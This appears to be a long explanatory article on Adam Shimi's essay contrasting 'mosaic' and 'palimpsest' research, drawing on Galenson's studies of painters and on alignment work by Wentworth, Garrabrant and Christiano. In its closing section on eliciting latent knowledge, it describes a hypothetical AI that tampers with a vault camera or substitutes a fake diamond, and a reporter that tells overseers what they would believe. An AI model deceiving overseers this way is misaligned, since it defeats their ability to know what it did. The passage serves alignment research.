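# Adam Shimi's "Mosaic and Palimpsests": two shapes of alignment research

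## The 2022 post and the study of painters behind it

Adam Shimi's *Mosaic and Palimpsests* is an essay about the shapes that bodies of research take as they grow. Shimi published it on 12 July 2022, while he led the epistemology team at Conjecture, a London AI safety company started earlier that year. The essay also appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss technical work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Shimi was mainly concerned with conceptual alignment research, meaning attempts to state that problem or frame solutions to it, mostly through argument and mathematics. Much of this work came out as blog posts, often dozens by one person over several years, and a newcomer could easily miss whether the posts added up to a theory or recorded a long change of mind.

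Shimi called the two kinds of research mosaics and palimpsests. A mosaic is a set of research works that all fit a simple, explicit structure fixed in advance, so that new work builds on old work. The structure may be a handful of assumptions about one subproblem or a whole paradigm. A palimpsest is a set of research works developed through iteration without a clear initial vision, so that new work corrects or replaces old work. The name comes from the manuscripts that medieval monks wrote over. Researchers keep revising a palimpsest because they have an intuition they cannot yet express properly, and each version is another attempt to express it.

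The works in a research mosaic depend on one another through the structure they share, even though people may think of tiles as separate pieces. Shimi classed his own essay as a palimpsest and expected to find it "limited or inadequate" soon.

Shimi adapted the distinction from *Old Masters and Young Geniuses*, a book on painters by the University of Chicago economist David Galenson.

### Galenson's two kinds of innovator

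In a lecture also called *Old masters and young geniuses*, Galenson (2009) recalled that he had started by asking why some painters' late pictures sell for more than their early ones, while for other painters it is the reverse. He explained the difference by distinguishing two ways of innovating. Conceptual innovators know what they want before they begin, plan it in detail, and then mostly carry out the plan. Experimental innovators have a goal too vague to plan for, so they work by trial and error, return to the same subject again and again, and seldom think they have achieved their goal.

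On this account, experimental innovators tend to do their most valued work late, because trial and error takes a long time to produce results. Conceptual innovators tend to do theirs early, because radical new ideas require a willingness to break with convention, which fades as people gain experience and their habits of thought set in.

Galenson (2003), in *The Life Cycles of Modern Artists*, built the contrast on Picasso and Cézanne. In the winter of 1906–07 Picasso filled sketchbooks with studies for *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon*, more than 400 by one art historian's estimate. He was 26 when he painted it, and it opened the way to Cubism. Cézanne spent a month of 1904 on a single still life while his friend Émile Bernard was staying in Aix. The colours and shapes changed almost every day, and Bernard thought the canvas could have passed for finished on any of those days. Cézanne signed fewer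 than one in ten of his paintings. A month before he died, at 67, he was still writing to Bernard about his slow progress.

Shimi also took other examples from Galenson. Andy Warhol, Herman Melville, Orson Welles and Albert Einstein are conceptual innovators like Picasso, and Jackson Pollock, Virginia Woolf, Alfred Hitchcock and Charles Darwin are experimental innovators like Cézanne.

The critic Roger Fry had already sketched something close to this idea in a 1933 Cambridge lecture, and had apologised to his audience for speculating. Galenson quantified it using auction sales from 1970 to 1997. For each painter, he estimated how price varied with the artist's age when he made the picture, after allowing for its size, its support (canvas or paper, for example) and the date of the sale. He estimated that a Cézanne painted at 67, when the artist's prices peaked, was worth about 15 times as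 much as one of the same size painted at 26. Picasso's prices peaked with the work he made at 26, and a picture from that year was worth more than four times as much as one he painted at 67.

He then counted reproductions in textbooks, reasoning that an illustration takes an author money and effort and is therefore a better sign of esteem than a passing mention. In 33 English-language textbooks, more than a third of the Cézannes date from the last eight years of his life, and nearly two-fifths of the Picassos from his twenties. A count of 31 French textbooks gave almost the same result. The most illustrated age was again 67 for Cézanne and 26 for Picasso, and curators had favoured work from the same ages in each painter's most recent full retrospective.

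Auction data may mislead because museums hold many of the best pictures and rarely sell them. Galenson checked this for Cézanne and found that the pictures missing from the market were disproportionately late and large, so the value of his work probably rises more steeply with his age than it does in the auction data.

By 2009 Galenson had studied more than 125 painters and reported that nearly all of them fitted his two types. The evidence is less impressive for painters in the middle of the range of peak ages than for those at either end. In his table of peak ages, measured by textbook illustrations, Pollock, classed as an old master, peaks at 38, while Matisse, classed as a young genius, peaks at 36. Pollock died at 44, so he could not have had a very late peak. Galenson also assigned the types himself, using letters, interviews and studio habits, when the painters' best periods were already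 well known.

### What Shimi changed

Shimi liked the pattern and found that he could not use it. He had three objections.

Shimi thought Galenson's categories were too tied to art. Galenson's experimental painters chase visual sensations and his conceptual painters express ideas, and it is unclear what that contrast would mean for a mathematician. Taken literally, it would make every alignment theorist conceptual. Shimi also thought Galenson relied too heavily on the creative process, because he identifies conceptual innovators mainly by how much they plan, as with preparatory drawings for a painting or outlines for a novel. Readers of research mostly see the results and not the preparation, and nearly every researcher prepares somehow. Finally, Shimi objected that Galenson sorts people. He could not place even himself, because his work is abstract but he revises it constantly.

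Shimi made two corrections. He kept only the core of Galenson's contrast, between confident structure and hesitant iteration, and he classified the output instead of the creator.

This means a researcher can finish a mosaic one year and start a palimpsest the next, and nobody has to decide which type he is. It also lets us ask whether one shape depends on the other. The evidence is mostly public, and anyone with a researcher's posts in date order can check whether the later ones take the earlier ones as given or replace them. That suits a young field, in which few people have a whole career to look back on.

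Galenson's measurements don't carry over to Shimi's version, which leaves out the makers, because his auction curves and textbook counts relate the value of a work to the age of its maker, for makers of a given type. Galenson's theory can also be tested, since a run of planners who peaked at 60 would count against it. The definitions of mosaic and palimpsest can't be tested this way because they imply nothing about when good work comes or how good it will be. Shimi did not collect new data to replace Galenson's.

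At one point Shimi reasoned as if Galenson's data still applied, although they describe types of people and he had just stopped classifying people. Among the open problems at the end of the essay, he asked how to speed up palimpsests. He worried that they derive from Galenson's experimental innovators, who mature late, and that people who expect powerful AI soon do not have decades to spare. A palimpsest by a 25-year-old may be slow for other reasons, but Galenson's figures on Cézanne are not evidence that it is.

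The second correction is also less complete than it looks. "In advance" and "without a clear initial vision" describe how a body of work began, which a reader cannot always tell from the finished pieces, because an author can rearrange a muddled inquiry into a sequence that looks planned from the start. Finding out whether the structure came first would take evidence such as the author's notebooks. Shimi had hoped to do without that kind of evidence, but in one borderline case he relied on his impression of how the researchers work.

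### How well the pattern has held up

Although the measurements do not carry over, it still matters a little whether they were right. The careers Galenson studied are the main outside evidence Shimi had for treating groping as a route to first-rate work, on a par with planning.

Economists of art have challenged that evidence. *Creativity and life cycles of artists* (Ginsburgh and Weyers, 2006) studied painters born between 1450 and 1634. According to Hellmanzik's summary in *Artistic styles* (2009), it found that the conceptual painters among them did not peak early and that Galenson's way of labelling artists was at times too restrictive. A reviewer of Galenson's earlier book *Painting Outside the Lines*, writing in *Leonardo*, accepted that there were tendencies to explain but suggested another cause: Cézanne had a private income and could afford to experiment for decades, while Picasso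 was poor and faced a market that paid for novelty.

Hellmanzik's own test used 29,243 auction sales of work by 214 artists born between 1850 and 1945. Hellmanzik grouped 133 of them by movement, following an art dictionary rather than judging how each artist worked, and estimated one peak age per movement. Cubism peaked at 32.9 and Pop Art at 32.6, while the Fauves peaked at 25.8 and the Nabis, a group of Paris painters of the 1890s, at 23.0. Hellmanzik read this as close to the reverse of Galenson's rule, because the movements with new concepts peaked later than those that mainly advanced technique.

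Hellmanzik called the method product-centred, and it is the closest this literature comes to Shimi's second correction. The result depends heavily on the labels, though a pattern that reversed once products were sorted would be a problem for Shimi's source. Galenson counts Fauvism as conceptual, and quotes the Fauve painter André Derain saying "We painted with theories, ideas", so an early peak among the Fauves fits his theory. Hellmanzik also did not quite sort products, because each artist keeps the same movement label for life, and a Picasso painted in 1960 is counted in the Cubist curve.

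The two camps disagree even about the Abstract Expressionists, whom Galenson regards as experimental. Hellmanzik put their peak at age 30.3. An article on VoxEU, an economics website, restated Galenson's view, using textbook illustrations to put the median peak age at 46 for the Abstract Expressionists and 34 for the next generation. The article's price comparison covers five artists from each group, though, while Hellmanzik had 22 Abstract Expressionists.

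Galenson's own published reply, in 2009, addressed different opponents, the psychologists who held that the discipline fixes the age of peak creativity, with poets peaking early and novelists late. He argued that "it is people, not activities" that matter, and that the psychologists had missed this because they lumped all poets together. *Creative Careers* (Weinberg and Galenson, 2019) extended the argument to scholarship, and in doing so addressed the complaint about subjective labels.

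They studied 31 Nobel laureates in economics, all born in or before 1926, and used citations to find each one's important years. They sampled up to 19 pages from the main work of each such year and used counts of certain features to place it on an index from conceptual to experimental. Equations, proofs, stated assumptions and mathematical appendices counted as conceptual, while references to particular places, periods and industries counted as experimental. Paul Samuelson scores as strongly conceptual. Robert Fogel, who spent decades accumulating evidence on American slavery, is nearly the most experimental of the 31. In their model, the most conceptual laureate is most likely to produce his single best work at about 25, and the most experimental in his mid-fifties.

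The direction of that result is more certain than its size. When Weinberg and Galenson replaced their citation dates with two other scholars' datings of the laureates' key work, the gap in average age between the two extremes fell from about 21 years to 13 with one set of dates and 10 with the other.

Two of Shimi's objections look different in light of this study. He had said that planning is invisible in research, but two economists had classified research from its published text three years before he wrote. They were, however, separating deduction from induction. A theorist who discards his formalism and rewrites it five times will fill his pages with equations every time and score as conceptual throughout, though Shimi would call the result a palimpsest.

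The laureates are evidence against his view on sorting people. Fixed differences between individuals account for 71.6% of the variance in the index, and age for only 1.1%, so these economists seem mostly to have stayed the same type. The 71.6% overstates the case, though, because with 31 people and only about 78 works, giving each person his own average would account for roughly two-fifths of the variance even if the scores were random.

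In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues studied careers without sorting scientists into types. They reconstructed the publication records of thousands of scientists in seven disciplines and scored each paper by its citations after ten years. A scientist's most-cited paper usually came within the first 20 years of their career. But when the researchers shuffled the scores at random among each scientist's papers, the distribution of this timing stayed the same, so it reflects only how many papers scientists publish each year. The most-cited paper was equally likely to fall anywhere in a scientist's sequence of papers, a finding they called the random-impact rule.

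In their model, the impact of a paper is the product Q × p, where p is the potential of the project, which is a matter of luck, and Q is the scientist's ability to make something of it. Q differs between scientists but stays constant through a career, which rules out experimental innovators who improve slowly and conceptual ones who burn out.

The same is true in art. In *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017), Liu, Wang and colleagues studied auction records, the kind of data Galenson used, for 3,480 artists. Each artist's three most expensive works fell at random points in the sequence of that artist's work.

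Galenson could answer, as he answered the psychologists, that an average can hide two groups. Pacific Standard's *When Do Great Artists Hit Peak Creativity?* reported a study of 221 famous painters who made their most expensive picture at 41.9 on average, an age that fits neither Picasso nor Cézanne. A mixture of early and late peaks could look flat in the same way, but only if the two groups cancelled almost exactly. That seems unlikely to happen by coincidence across the disciplines, decades and career lengths in which Sinatra and colleagues found the same flatness.

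It is more plausible that Galenson's rule holds only among the very eminent, if it holds at all. *Scientific elite revisited* (2020) found that scientists' Nobel-winning papers tend to come early in their output, contrary to the random-impact rule. The laureates' other leading papers follow that rule. But the early prizewinning papers may be explained by the fact that Nobel committees honour only living scientists, often decades after the work, which favours work done when young.

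### Whether palimpsests come before mosaics

Shimi also guessed, in a parenthesis, that mosaics may need earlier palimpsests, because someone has to flounder before anyone can lay down a structure worth filling in. He gave no evidence for this, but research on hot streaks addresses a similar question.

A hot streak is a run of unusually successful work. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that each top work comes at a random point in a career, but that top works cluster together. A scientist's two most cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to come back to back as expected by chance, and an artist's two most expensive works were 1.48 times as likely. *Mid-career pitfall of consecutive success in science* (2024) confirmed the clustering of high-impact papers in a separate data set.

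Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues then looked at what people do just before a streak begins, in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (2021). They traced 2,128 artists, 4,337 film directors and 20,040 scientists, and used machine learning and citation networks to sort each person's works into styles or topics. They measured how widely each person ranged using entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of works in style or topic i. Entropy is zero when all the works fall under one style or topic, and highest when each work has its own. They called high entropy "exploration" and low entropy "exploitation".

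In all three groups, people explored more widely than expected before a streak and narrowed their focus once it began. Exploration followed by exploitation raised the chance of starting a streak by 20.5% over the baseline for artists, 13.8% for directors and 19.2% for scientists. Exploration or exploitation alone lowered it. The topic scientists settled on was less likely to be the latest, most cited or most popular of those they had tried, so they were not simply repeating their last success. They also worked in smaller teams before the streak and larger ones during it.

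This seems like a quantitative version of Shimi's guess, and the team sizes fit too, since an explicit structure is easier for other people to join. But entropy measures changes of subject, and a palimpsest need not change its subject. Its author may return to one question for ten years and rewrite the answer each time, which counts as pure exploitation, the focused phase, by this measure. Cézanne, for example, painted Mont Sainte-Victoire dozens of times. Pollock is the clearest example of this mismatch. Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues cite his drip paintings of 1946–50 as an example of exploitation, while Galenson classifies him as an experimental innovator who found the picture while making it.

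So the study supports a looser claim, that people benefit from exploring before they commit themselves. The evidence for this is only a correlation, and people whose streak came at the very start of their careers had no earlier work to check for exploration. The study also follows each person separately, so it could miss cases where someone else did the floundering behind a mosaic. To test Shimi's guess properly, readers would need to go through bodies of work and record whether each piece builds on the earlier ones or replaces them.

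Galenson's favourite case suggests that such readers would have trouble knowing what to include. Before Picasso painted the *Demoiselles*, he drew those 400 or so studies, which Galenson counts as planning, the mark of a conceptual innovator. If Picasso had exhibited each study as he finished it, they might have looked much like a palimpsest.

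## Work that fits one structure: Yudkowsky, Wentworth and Garrabrant

Shimi considered the Sequences the most obvious mosaic in alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of work on the risks of AI, published these several hundred blog posts on rationality and AI between 2006 and 2009, and they drew many researchers into the field. Shimi thought the posts all built on one another, often implicitly, and expressed a single worldview.

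Three of Yudkowsky's posts show how the later ones depend on the earlier ones. *An Alien God* (2007) described evolution as a process that optimises without foresight, keeping whatever happened to reproduce. *Thou Art Godshatter*, from the same month, applied this to human desires. Evolution could not build creatures that calculate their reproductive success, so it left people with many separate wants that had once tended to help them reproduce, such as the tastes for sugar, company and novelty. *Value is Fragile* (2009) assumes that human values have many parts and argues that an AI with nearly all of them could still produce a worthless future. For example, an AI that lacked only boredom might replay its single best experience for ever. Yudkowsky opened that post by remarking that its thesis relied on more of his earlier writing than any other.

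A critic of the 2009 post may therefore find that they really disagree with something Yudkowsky wrote in 2007. But some conclusions don't depend on every earlier claim. People plainly have many values, so the fragility argument would still have force if Yudkowsky's evolutionary explanation of those values were wrong.

Shimi extended the label to "really everything written by Eliezer", which is too generous, because Yudkowsky, at least, did some floundering before the mosaic. In the late 1990s he believed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right by itself. He later decided that this was a serious mistake, and described the change in a series of posts in 2008.

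### Wentworth's natural abstractions

Independent researcher John Wentworth's work on natural abstraction is a harder test of the category because it appeared in stages, some of which failed. Wentworth set out the hypothesis in April 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. It has three parts: most physical systems have a short summary containing everything relevant to what happens far away; people's everyday concepts are those summaries; and many kinds of mind would learn roughly the same ones. For example, a gear contains a vast number of moving atoms, but you need only one number, its angle of rotation, to predict the rest of the gearbox.

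This matters for alignment because people care about trees and friends, and nobody knows how to define either in terms of particles. If an AI system forms the same concepts people do, its designers might find them inside the system and use them to specify what it should do.

The post looks like a tile in a mosaic. Wentworth listed four earlier posts and explained what each contributed, from the basic mathematics to an argument that chaos destroys most fine detail in physical systems.

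The central definition today is that of a natural latent. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. Given two observations, X₁ and X₂, a latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). Once you know Λ, X₁ gives you no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). You can work out Λ from either observation alone.

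In an example from *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, Alice draws random green and purple lines, copies the picture, erases the purple lines from the copy and sends it to Bob, who adds his own purple lines. The green lines are a natural latent over the two finished pictures because they account for everything the pictures share (mediation) and you can read them off either one (redundancy). Alice's whole picture also satisfies mediation, but it fails redundancy because you can't recover her purple lines from Bob's picture. You can read the number of green lines off either picture, but that number fails mediation because the pictures also share the lines' positions.

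In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) used this definition to prove a theorem about translation. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latents, each of which satisfies mediation. If the first agent's latent is natural, it is a function of the second agent's latent, whatever that is. This is because X₁ and X₂ each determine the natural latent, so they share it, and anything they share has to pass through the second agent's latent.

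The converse also holds. The second agent could use either X₁ or X₂ as its latent, because each trivially satisfies mediation. To keep the guarantee in both cases, the first agent's latent must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone. This is the definition of redundancy, so no weaker condition would give the first agent the same guarantee.

Real cases satisfy the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell also tracked the errors. In one example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The two results usually agree, but they can differ if the coin is nearly fair, so someone who has seen one batch still has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other batch's result. The theorem then implies that someone who knew the coin's bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of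 uncertainty about the result, compared with one bit for a single fair toss.

The theorem's assumptions are stronger than they may look. Both agents must divide the world into the same X₁ and X₂ and make the same predictions about them. A tiny difference in their predictions can produce a much larger difference in their natural latents. The original hypothesis was about minds with different designs and histories, but the theorem covers them only once they agree about the observations.

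### What changed between 2021 and 2025

In 2021 Wentworth planned to simulate realistic systems, compute which information survives at a distance, and check whether it matched human concepts. He would then train models on the same systems to see what they learned. He hoped to build a kind of thermometer for abstractions that anyone could point at the world, and expected to spend at least six months on the project.

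Most of what followed was theory. Later in 2021 Wentworth published the Telephone Theorem, named after the children's game. It concerns a long chain of variables, each depending only on the one before. In the limit, any piece of information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost. A box of gas behaves somewhat like this, since collisions soon destroy an observer's information about individual molecules but leave the total energy unchanged.

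Wentworth then tried several definitions of an abstraction. One used the information that remains when you repeatedly redraw each variable at random, given all the others. Another used the smallest latent variable that makes all the variables independent. He dropped an early attempt to compute abstractions by linear approximation. He also hoped to prove that abstractions lead to a convenient class of probability distributions, the exponential family, but the proof failed, and he later put an 80% chance on the claim itself being false.

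In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Chan, Lang and Jenner reported those setbacks after discussing the work with him. They also gave the first full formal proof of the Telephone Theorem, about a year and a half after Wentworth sketched one. They welcomed the direction of the research but found that none of its theorems established the main claims, such as that different minds would learn the same abstractions or that the summaries would be short.

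They also worried that nobody had run a major experiment, although Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as mainly empirical. He had run some small checks on networks that recognize handwritten digits. He accepted most of the gaps they had found in the theory, and replied that he was trying to reach the right answers quickly, not yet to produce a defensible proof.

Evidence from elsewhere was mixed. Chan, Lang and Jenner cited image-recognition networks that develop similar internal circuits, but also networks that learn different representations from the same data in the same order. Wentworth and Lorell later pointed to signs that modern networks largely converge. This supports the hypothesis somewhat, though the networks might resemble one another because they mostly learn from text and pictures that people made.

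Natural latents were the main subject in 2023 and 2024. The definition changed again, and *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* uses a stronger redundancy condition than the earlier posts. In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, a theorem about latents that only nearly meet the conditions. They claimed that if you discarded such a latent and redrew it from one observation alone, the new latent would be nearly as redundant. In October, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that the proof was wrong.

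Two weeks later, Lorell (2025) proved a replacement in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The earlier attempt had measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q), which gives little weight to outcomes that are rare under P, even if they are common under Q. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, so it penalises mismatches in both directions. Under this measure, the redrawn latent's errors are at most five times the sum of the original latent's errors. Lorell was unsure whether to move their other results to the new measure.

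Harwood and Gillen later worked on a related conjecture that if a latent with some randomness nearly meets the conditions, one without randomness does almost as well. In a family of test cases, the best latent without randomness never seemed to have more than twice the total error of the best latent overall, but they had not proved that this holds in general.

In *The Plan* (2025), the annual update on his programme, Wentworth said that by the end of 2025 his main focus had moved beyond natural latents. He called them a "major foothold" and described the search for the next one as wide open. Natural latents identify which information a high-level description should contain, but not how to represent it or what laws connect the variables. Wentworth also wanted to learn about abstractions by looking inside trained networks, and thought that side of the problem was even less understood.

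Wentworth has both added to his early work and replaced parts of it. Since before 2021, his basic picture has been that distant parts of the world are independent given a short summary. The mediation condition is a version of that idea, and he still counts the Telephone Theorem as established. But he has rewritten the definition of an abstraction several times and replaced at least one theorem with another. The programme is a mosaic if we take the basic picture as its structure, but closer to a palimpsest if we take the definitions.

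Shimi allows the structure to be a whole paradigm, so he could reply that revising definitions is ordinary work inside a fixed framework. But a broad enough framework could accommodate almost any revision, and then calling the work a mosaic would tell a reader very little.

### Garrabrant's formalisms and Flint's definition

Scott Garrabrant's two bodies of work fit the category better. *Cartesian Frames* (2020) starts from a table with a row for each thing an agent might do, a column for each way its environment might be, and the resulting world in each cell. Garrabrant defined other notions from the table. For instance, an agent can ensure an outcome if some row leads to it in every column. *Finite Factored Sets* (2021) starts from a set of possible worlds and a list of independent factors whose values together determine exactly one world. The history of a variable is the smallest group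 of factors that determines it, and one variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's. If the factors are two coin tosses, the first toss comes before whether the tosses match, because the match depends on both. Garrabrant proved that the histories of two variables have no factors in common exactly when the variables are independent under every way of assigning probabilities to the separate factors. With two fair coins, the first toss is independent of whether the tosses match, even though their histories share a factor, but biasing the second coin makes them dependent. Each work builds its later definitions and proofs on its opening definitions, so a reader can see the structure without knowing how Garrabrant arrived at it.

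Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) is a stranger choice, because it is a single essay and Shimi defined a mosaic as a set of works. Flint defined an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting points, even if something disturbs it. A program that finds the square root of two by successive improvement qualifies, because it will still reach the answer if you change its current guess. A satellite in orbit does not, because a push leaves it in a different orbit. Flint tested the definition on a series of such cases, and in that sense the definition is the essay's structure and the cases are its tiles. But a single essay cannot show whether later research would build on the definition or replace it.

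### What makes mosaics hard to criticise

Shimi thought that mosaics attract attention but get little useful criticism, and he described three common reactions to them. Some readers take the time to understand a mosaic, and it then shapes their thinking so thoroughly that it seems obviously correct and they stop noticing its assumptions. Others see only its outline and don't know enough to examine its assumptions or comment in detail. Still others find an assumption so ridiculous that they reject the work as worthless and won't consider what follows from it. Authors also tend to present mosaics confidently, which makes the problem worse.

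Shimi made a large exception for Yudkowsky's work, which he considered the most obvious mosaic of all. He thought much of alignment research grew out of productive disagreement with that original mosaic, by people who accepted the core problem but rejected or adapted some of Yudkowsky's assumptions. He pointed to a 2022 post in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano went through his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky.

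Natural abstraction is a second example. Chan, Lang and Jenner studied the work closely enough to formalise its theorems and still had serious objections. They wrote partly because they thought some junior researchers were too optimistic about its progress, which does fit Shimi's first reaction.

But they also had a simpler explanation for the lack of criticism. A loose claim is harder to refute than a precise one, because a critic has to refute every reading of it instead of finding a single counterexample. The 2025 theorem supports this explanation, since it was precise and two outsiders overturned it within about two months.

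A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* raised a good objection early on, despite having little mathematics to work with, by separating the claim that some abstractions are useful from the claim that they are unique. Scientists can predict a sled's speed from a handful of variables, which supports usefulness, but alignment becomes much easier only if people and AI systems settle on the same abstractions. Wentworth's reply to a different commenter bears on uniqueness. He claimed that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, so two minds with a concept of snow will not have slightly different concepts of it. Otherwise, he argued, nobody could learn a word from a few examples. The argument is decent evidence about people, who have similar brains, and much weaker evidence about machines. Two years later Chan, Lang and Jenner found that none of the mathematics addressed discreteness.

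### Normal science and rival mosaics

Shimi compared work on a mosaic to what the historian Thomas Kuhn called normal science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that scientists spend most of their time solving puzzles within a shared framework, or paradigm, without questioning it. This lets them pursue its consequences in great detail, and eventually exposes the anomalies that overturn it. Shimi thought mosaics let researchers get the same benefit from a productive set of assumptions.

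The comparison is weaker for anomalies. Kuhn was describing whole communities, where many people work on the same puzzles and notice when one can't be solved. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a directory of alignment agendas, estimates that the agenda has one to ten full-time researchers. With so few people, a faulty assumption could go unnoticed for years.

Shimi also thought that mosaics, like paradigms, coexist badly because their assumptions clash (a "jealous lover" quality), even though a field gains from exploring several at once. *When do we want all our research eggs in the same paradigm basket?* argues for pluralism on the grounds that scientists have pursued parallel lines of research far more often than Kuhn's picture of one paradigm at a time suggests.

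Alignment has at least one example of different approaches coexisting, Wentworth's and Garrabrant's. Shallow Review's entry on natural abstractions includes a paper on factored space models that Garrabrant wrote with Lang and others. But Wentworth and Garrabrant both start from probability and independence, so their assumptions were unlikely to clash much.

### Questions for judging a mosaic

Shimi proposed correcting an oversimplified mosaic by confronting it with the complexity it had left out. Chan, Lang and Jenner did this with an example of two particles that are always on the same side of a line. Each particle's position gives information about the other's, so by Wentworth's definitions the positions contain redundant information. But physicists often describe two particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and in that description the redundancy can disappear. Wentworth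 replied that physical influences are local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide up the world. His critics doubted that this would exclude every other reasonable description.

A second complication is that information theory ignores how much computation it takes to extract information, so by its measures a well-encrypted message contains all the information in the original. The 2025 translation theorem has the same limitation. It guarantees that a translation between two agents' concepts exists, but finding it might be hopelessly difficult.

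Shimi also asked whether some mosaics are essentially correct and need no questioning from outside, and suggested Wentworth's True Names as a possible example. Wentworth used "True Name" to mean a mathematical definition that captures a concept so well that it still holds when a powerful optimiser looks for loopholes. The definition of natural latents has one property you would want in a True Name, because no weaker condition guarantees translation. But every real case departs from the definition a little, and Wentworth and Lorell have not settled how to measure those departures, so it is too early to exempt the definition from outside questioning.

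An evaluator can take three questions from Shimi's post: what the structure left out, whether anyone who understands the work but rejects one of its assumptions has criticised it, and whether there is good reason to think it is simply correct.

The cases suggest four more, which are not in the post:

- Which part of the work is supposed to stay fixed? Wentworth's basic picture has survived since 2020, but his definitions have not.
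- What else falls if one piece fails? The faulty theorem of August 2025 left the translation theorem standing, because that proof did not use it.
- Are the claims precise enough for a single counterexample to refute them?
- Has anyone run the test that the author proposed at the start? A mosaic can keep growing without it, since each new theorem needs only to fit the ones already there.

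## Work that rewrites itself: Christiano, and the harder cases of Byrnes, Hubinger and Kosoy

Shimi's main example of a palimpsest is the work of Paul Christiano, whose many blog posts return to the same few topics, either to approach them from a slightly different angle or to correct a fault in the previous version. By the time Filan (2021) interviewed him for a podcast, Christiano had completed a doctorate in learning theory, run OpenAI's language model alignment team and moved to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. Much of his work over that decade concerned how people can direct an AI system that knows more than they do.

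### From indirect normativity to eliciting latent knowledge

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to write down a goal that a powerful AI could pursue without disaster. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a procedure that works out what is good, instead of specifying the good directly. Christiano's procedure put a simulated person in a hypothetical environment with enormous resources, and the AI's goal would be whatever that person eventually decided on. He claimed that, as far as he knew, this was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results, but he didn't think it solved the problem.

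He later explained two problems with it. The definition amounted to a program that would output the right answer if run for a very long time, but an AI capable of seizing power might still be unable to work out that answer. The imagined people might also be so unlike real ones that they reached bad conclusions.

Amplification avoids both problems because a real person supplies the judgement during training. But an unaided person can't judge work on a complicated enough task, such as designing a transit system. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed giving the person help from the model. The person breaks a question into smaller ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to predict the answers this team would give. At first the model answers at random, so it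 can learn only what the person can answer alone. Once it can handle simple questions, the team can answer slightly harder ones, and the model learns those next.

Christiano and colleagues tested this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break questions up, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But they had chosen problems with a known way to break them up, and acknowledged that the results gave no evidence about whether people can do the same for real tasks.

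Amplification also requires that the team overseeing the model can follow any reasoning the model might use. Otherwise the model could act on something the team doesn't know. Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) tried to define what an overseer would need for this. Roughly, an overseer is universal if, given somewhat more resources than any particular computation, it has better-informed beliefs than anyone could reasonably attribute to that computation.

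"Better-informed" is hard to define. It can't mean more accurate on every question, because a lucky guesser will sometimes beat an expert. Christiano therefore compared the two from the standpoint of a third party. Let E₁ be the overseer's expectations, E₂ the computation's and E the third party's. Then E₁ dominates E₂ if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two,

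E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

This means the third party keeps trusting the overseer, whatever they learn about the two sets of beliefs. If they learn that the overseer's estimate of X is 10 and the computation's is 20, their own estimate will be 10.

The definition depends on who the third party is, and Christiano hoped a better definition would avoid this. He called the property "ascription universality", partly to save less awkward names for the better definitions he expected later.

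He also came to doubt that amplification could meet this standard. A model might learn to predict the world from huge amounts of video, through a process too complex for anyone to break into steps and delegate. His next proposal, imitative generalization, was to search for a model that predicts the data well and that people can understand, perhaps with help from AI assistants. But the best predictive model might not contain any of the concepts people use.

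Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) isolated this difficulty in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. A sophisticated enough plan could replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The prediction model must represent the tampering somehow, because it correctly predicts the resulting picture. The problem is to train a "reporter", an extra part of the model that answers questions about what is really happening.

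Two very different reporters would do equally well if trained in the obvious way, on cases simple enough for people to know the answer. A direct translator puts the model's knowledge into human terms, while a human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe. They would disagree only when the tampering was too subtle for people to notice.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu then tried to find training data that would separate the two reporters. They considered people who stage their own tampering and so know what happened, AI assistants that improve human understanding, and imitative generalization. They found a counterexample to each, even assuming the methods had no other faults. The report's appendices also revisited indirect normativity, replacing the vast hypothetical computation of 2012 with questions about the future that an AI should find easier to answer.

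ARC's next approach was to explain why a model behaves as it does on ordinary inputs, so that people could notice if it later produced the same behaviour for a different reason. The 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* described this research as a new proof system. Christiano left for the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024, and ARC continued without him.

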